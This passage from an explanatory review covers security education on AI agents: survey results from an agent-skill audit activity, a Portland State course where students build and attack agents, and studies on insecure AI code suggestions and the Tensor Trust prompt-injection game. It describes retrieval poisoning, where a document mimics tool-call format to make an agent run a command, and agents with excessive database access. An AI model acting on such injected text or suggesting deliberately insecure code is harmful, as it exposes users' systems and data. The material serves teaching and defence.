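| Statement | Average before | Average after | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can apply an audit workflow to a skill | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| I can identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
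| I can explain security concerns using evidence | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| I can decide what should happen before someone installs or uses a skill | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The rise is probably not due to chance. On the first statement, eight students moved to agreement and none moved away from it. If both directions were equally likely, all eight would move the same way about one time in 128.

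But the ratings measure confidence, and the students had just practised an audit workflow, so they would naturally feel able to apply one. Confidence can also mislead. In their first answers, the students were most confident about deciding what should happen before installation, yet only one of the 11 mentioned reading a skill's instructions when asked what to check before approving new software. Seven said they would rely on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the software's source.

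The written answers are slightly better evidence of learning. Before the activity, seven students said, mostly in general terms, that skills can do more than scripts. Afterwards, six said more specifically that an audit has to cover the agent's behaviour as well as the code. One wrote that code can be "completely harmless while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior". Another learned only from the scanner that a setting would keep the agent running in the background. These answers show that some students understood the lesson, but not that they could apply it to a new skill.

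Half of the class answered both surveys, and those students may have liked the activity more than the rest. One instructor taught both courses, and there was no control group. Wen and colleagues can't separate the effects of the instructor, the scanner and the students' existing habits. They didn't collect the worksheets, which would have shown how each student's verdicts changed, but they plan to do so in a larger study that will also test students on unseen skills.

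### Building an agent before attacking it

Students at Portland State University spend much longer on the subject and build the systems they attack. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that the university ran in spring and autumn 2024. Students compare language models, build document-search applications and agents, attack vulnerable examples, and then use AI for security work such as analysing malicious code. The university lists it as a four-credit course (*CS 475 Generative Security Application Engineering*, 2026).

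In one exercise, students start with an agent that has broad access to a database and can delete a table if a user asks. They then use a safer version whose single tool runs one fixed lookup and accepts only letters and digits in usernames. These limits block both direct requests to delete data and database commands hidden in a username.

The lookup returns a user's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker may be able to crack. In the published code, the tool doesn't check who is asking, so anyone who can use the agent can get anyone else's hash. It needs the ownership check that FinBot's file server lacked. The Tacoma worksheet could help students notice the problem, because one of its questions is what they are authorising the agent to do.

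Another exercise combines retrieval poisoning with excessive agency. The agent can search documents and run system commands. A poisoned document about a Pokémon character contains text that imitates the agent's tool-call format. When a user asks about the character, the agent retrieves the document and runs the command in it, which only fetches a web page. As with FinBot's vendor assistant, the most reliable fix is to remove the command tool.

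Tacoma's students practise deciding whether to accept something another person wrote, while Portland State's see in the code why a repair works. Feng's *Generative Security Applications* describes weekly exercises, class presentations and a final project. The curriculum paper reports no data on what students learned.

### Distrusting AI code and submitting it anyway

Students can know about a risk and still not act on it. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aware but Unprepared* using Bifröst, a classroom tool that connects a code editor to a model they had trained to suggest insecure code. All 61 students had some security education, and 51 had completed undergraduate security coursework. Thirty-one said they distrusted the security of AI-written code.

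The students had two programming tasks, and the instructions for both didn't mention security. In the first, they wrote code to encrypt data, and the model suggested a weak method that leaves patterns in the data visible. In the second, they wrote a function that runs system commands, and the suggested code could let an attacker add their own commands. Students could change or reject the suggestions.

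Scanners found the insecure code in 58 of 61 submissions for the first task and 60 of 61 for the second. Of the 31 students who distrusted AI-written code, 28 still submitted the weak encryption. Some students might have written the same flaws themselves, but the study had no comparison group using an ordinary model to measure how many. Still, the results show that very few students checked for security without a reminder.

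The Tacoma worksheet includes instructions to look for risks, so even a perfectly completed one wouldn't show that a student would inspect a skill when busy with something else.

After the tasks, Park, Park and colleagues sent each student a report explaining the flaws in their code. Among the 21 students whose surveys could be matched, the number who distrusted AI-written code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers didn't repeat the programming tasks, and distrust had helped few students avoid flaws the first time, so the survey is weak evidence that the students would write safer code.

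### What controlled studies have tested

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to training in assessing AI agents and then tested their skill. The closest experiment, Frazier and Damevski's *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), concerns ordinary software. Students were randomly assigned to see a security flaw either in their own project code, where an AI had inserted it, or in a textbook-style example. In written comments, students preferred examples from their own code. But across the 71 students, none of the six ratings of learning differed significantly between the groups, and the study didn't test their skills.

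People's ratings of how much they learned are a poor substitute for a test. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), a study of lessons on recycling and public transport, people who played a text-based game reported learning less than people who read an essay. A day later, the players scored higher on a five-question quiz (2.60 versus 2.07). That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust the ratings over the scores.

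Other controlled studies tested factors other than teaching. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared developers who used no AI with developers who used the free or paid version of Gemini. *Security Incentivization* (2026) compared student teams rewarded for reducing security problems with teams rewarded for general code quality.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the largest study of behaviour, analysed 563,349 attacks from an online game, Tensor Trust, rather than a course. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded their account, and they tried to break into other players' accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. Players who returned within a week of a successful attack changed their defence in 78% of cases. Similar attacks then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other defenders.

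This is encouraging for courses that have students attack a system, repair it and attack again. But players chose whether to return and make repairs, so the more motivated ones may account for much of the improvement. Players also learned to attack. When an attack broke a player's defences, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, though most of this reuse came from people who were already active attackers.

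### A trial that would measure learning

Researchers could test the Tacoma activity like this:

1. **Random assignment.** Half the students do the activity. The others spend the same time on ordinary code review, with the same instructor and scanner, and do the activity after the trial.
2. **Unseen agents.** Every student assesses eight unfamiliar agents, each with a different skill installed, without a scanner. Four are safe. The other four have flaws in different places, such as the instructions, a setting, a script or the agent's permissions.
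3. **Scored findings.** Markers who don't know which group a student was in count the real flaws found, the false alarms and the proposed changes that work when tested.
4. **Delayed retest.** Two months later, students assess eight new agents of similar difficulty. Half the students get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is harder.

The safe agents are there because training can make people suspicious of everything. *ShieldUp!* (2025) tested a game that teaches people to recognise online scams. Players became better at spotting scams but also more suspicious of genuine offers. After 21 days, the extra suspicion had faded but the improvement remained.

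A simple score can take both kinds of error into account:

score = share of risky agents flagged − share of safe agents flagged

A student who flags three of the four risky agents and one of the four safe ones scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A student who answers "require changes" every time scores zero.

The trial would need more students than Tacoma had. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

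n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) requires 63 students in each group, or 126 in all. With 22 students, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect (d of about 1.2), so several universities would have to run it together. If they assigned whole classes instead of individual students, they would need even more students, because classmates share an instructor and tend to get similar results.

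The trial should also include a task like those in Bifröst. Some weeks after the retest, students could use a practice computer with no real data to do an ordinary assignment that a ready-made skill would make easier. The instructions wouldn't mention security, and the researchers would explain the purpose afterwards. They would record who read the skill before installing it and who changed or refused it. If trained students did well on the written test but installed the skill unread as often as the others, the course would need to spend more time building the habit of checking.
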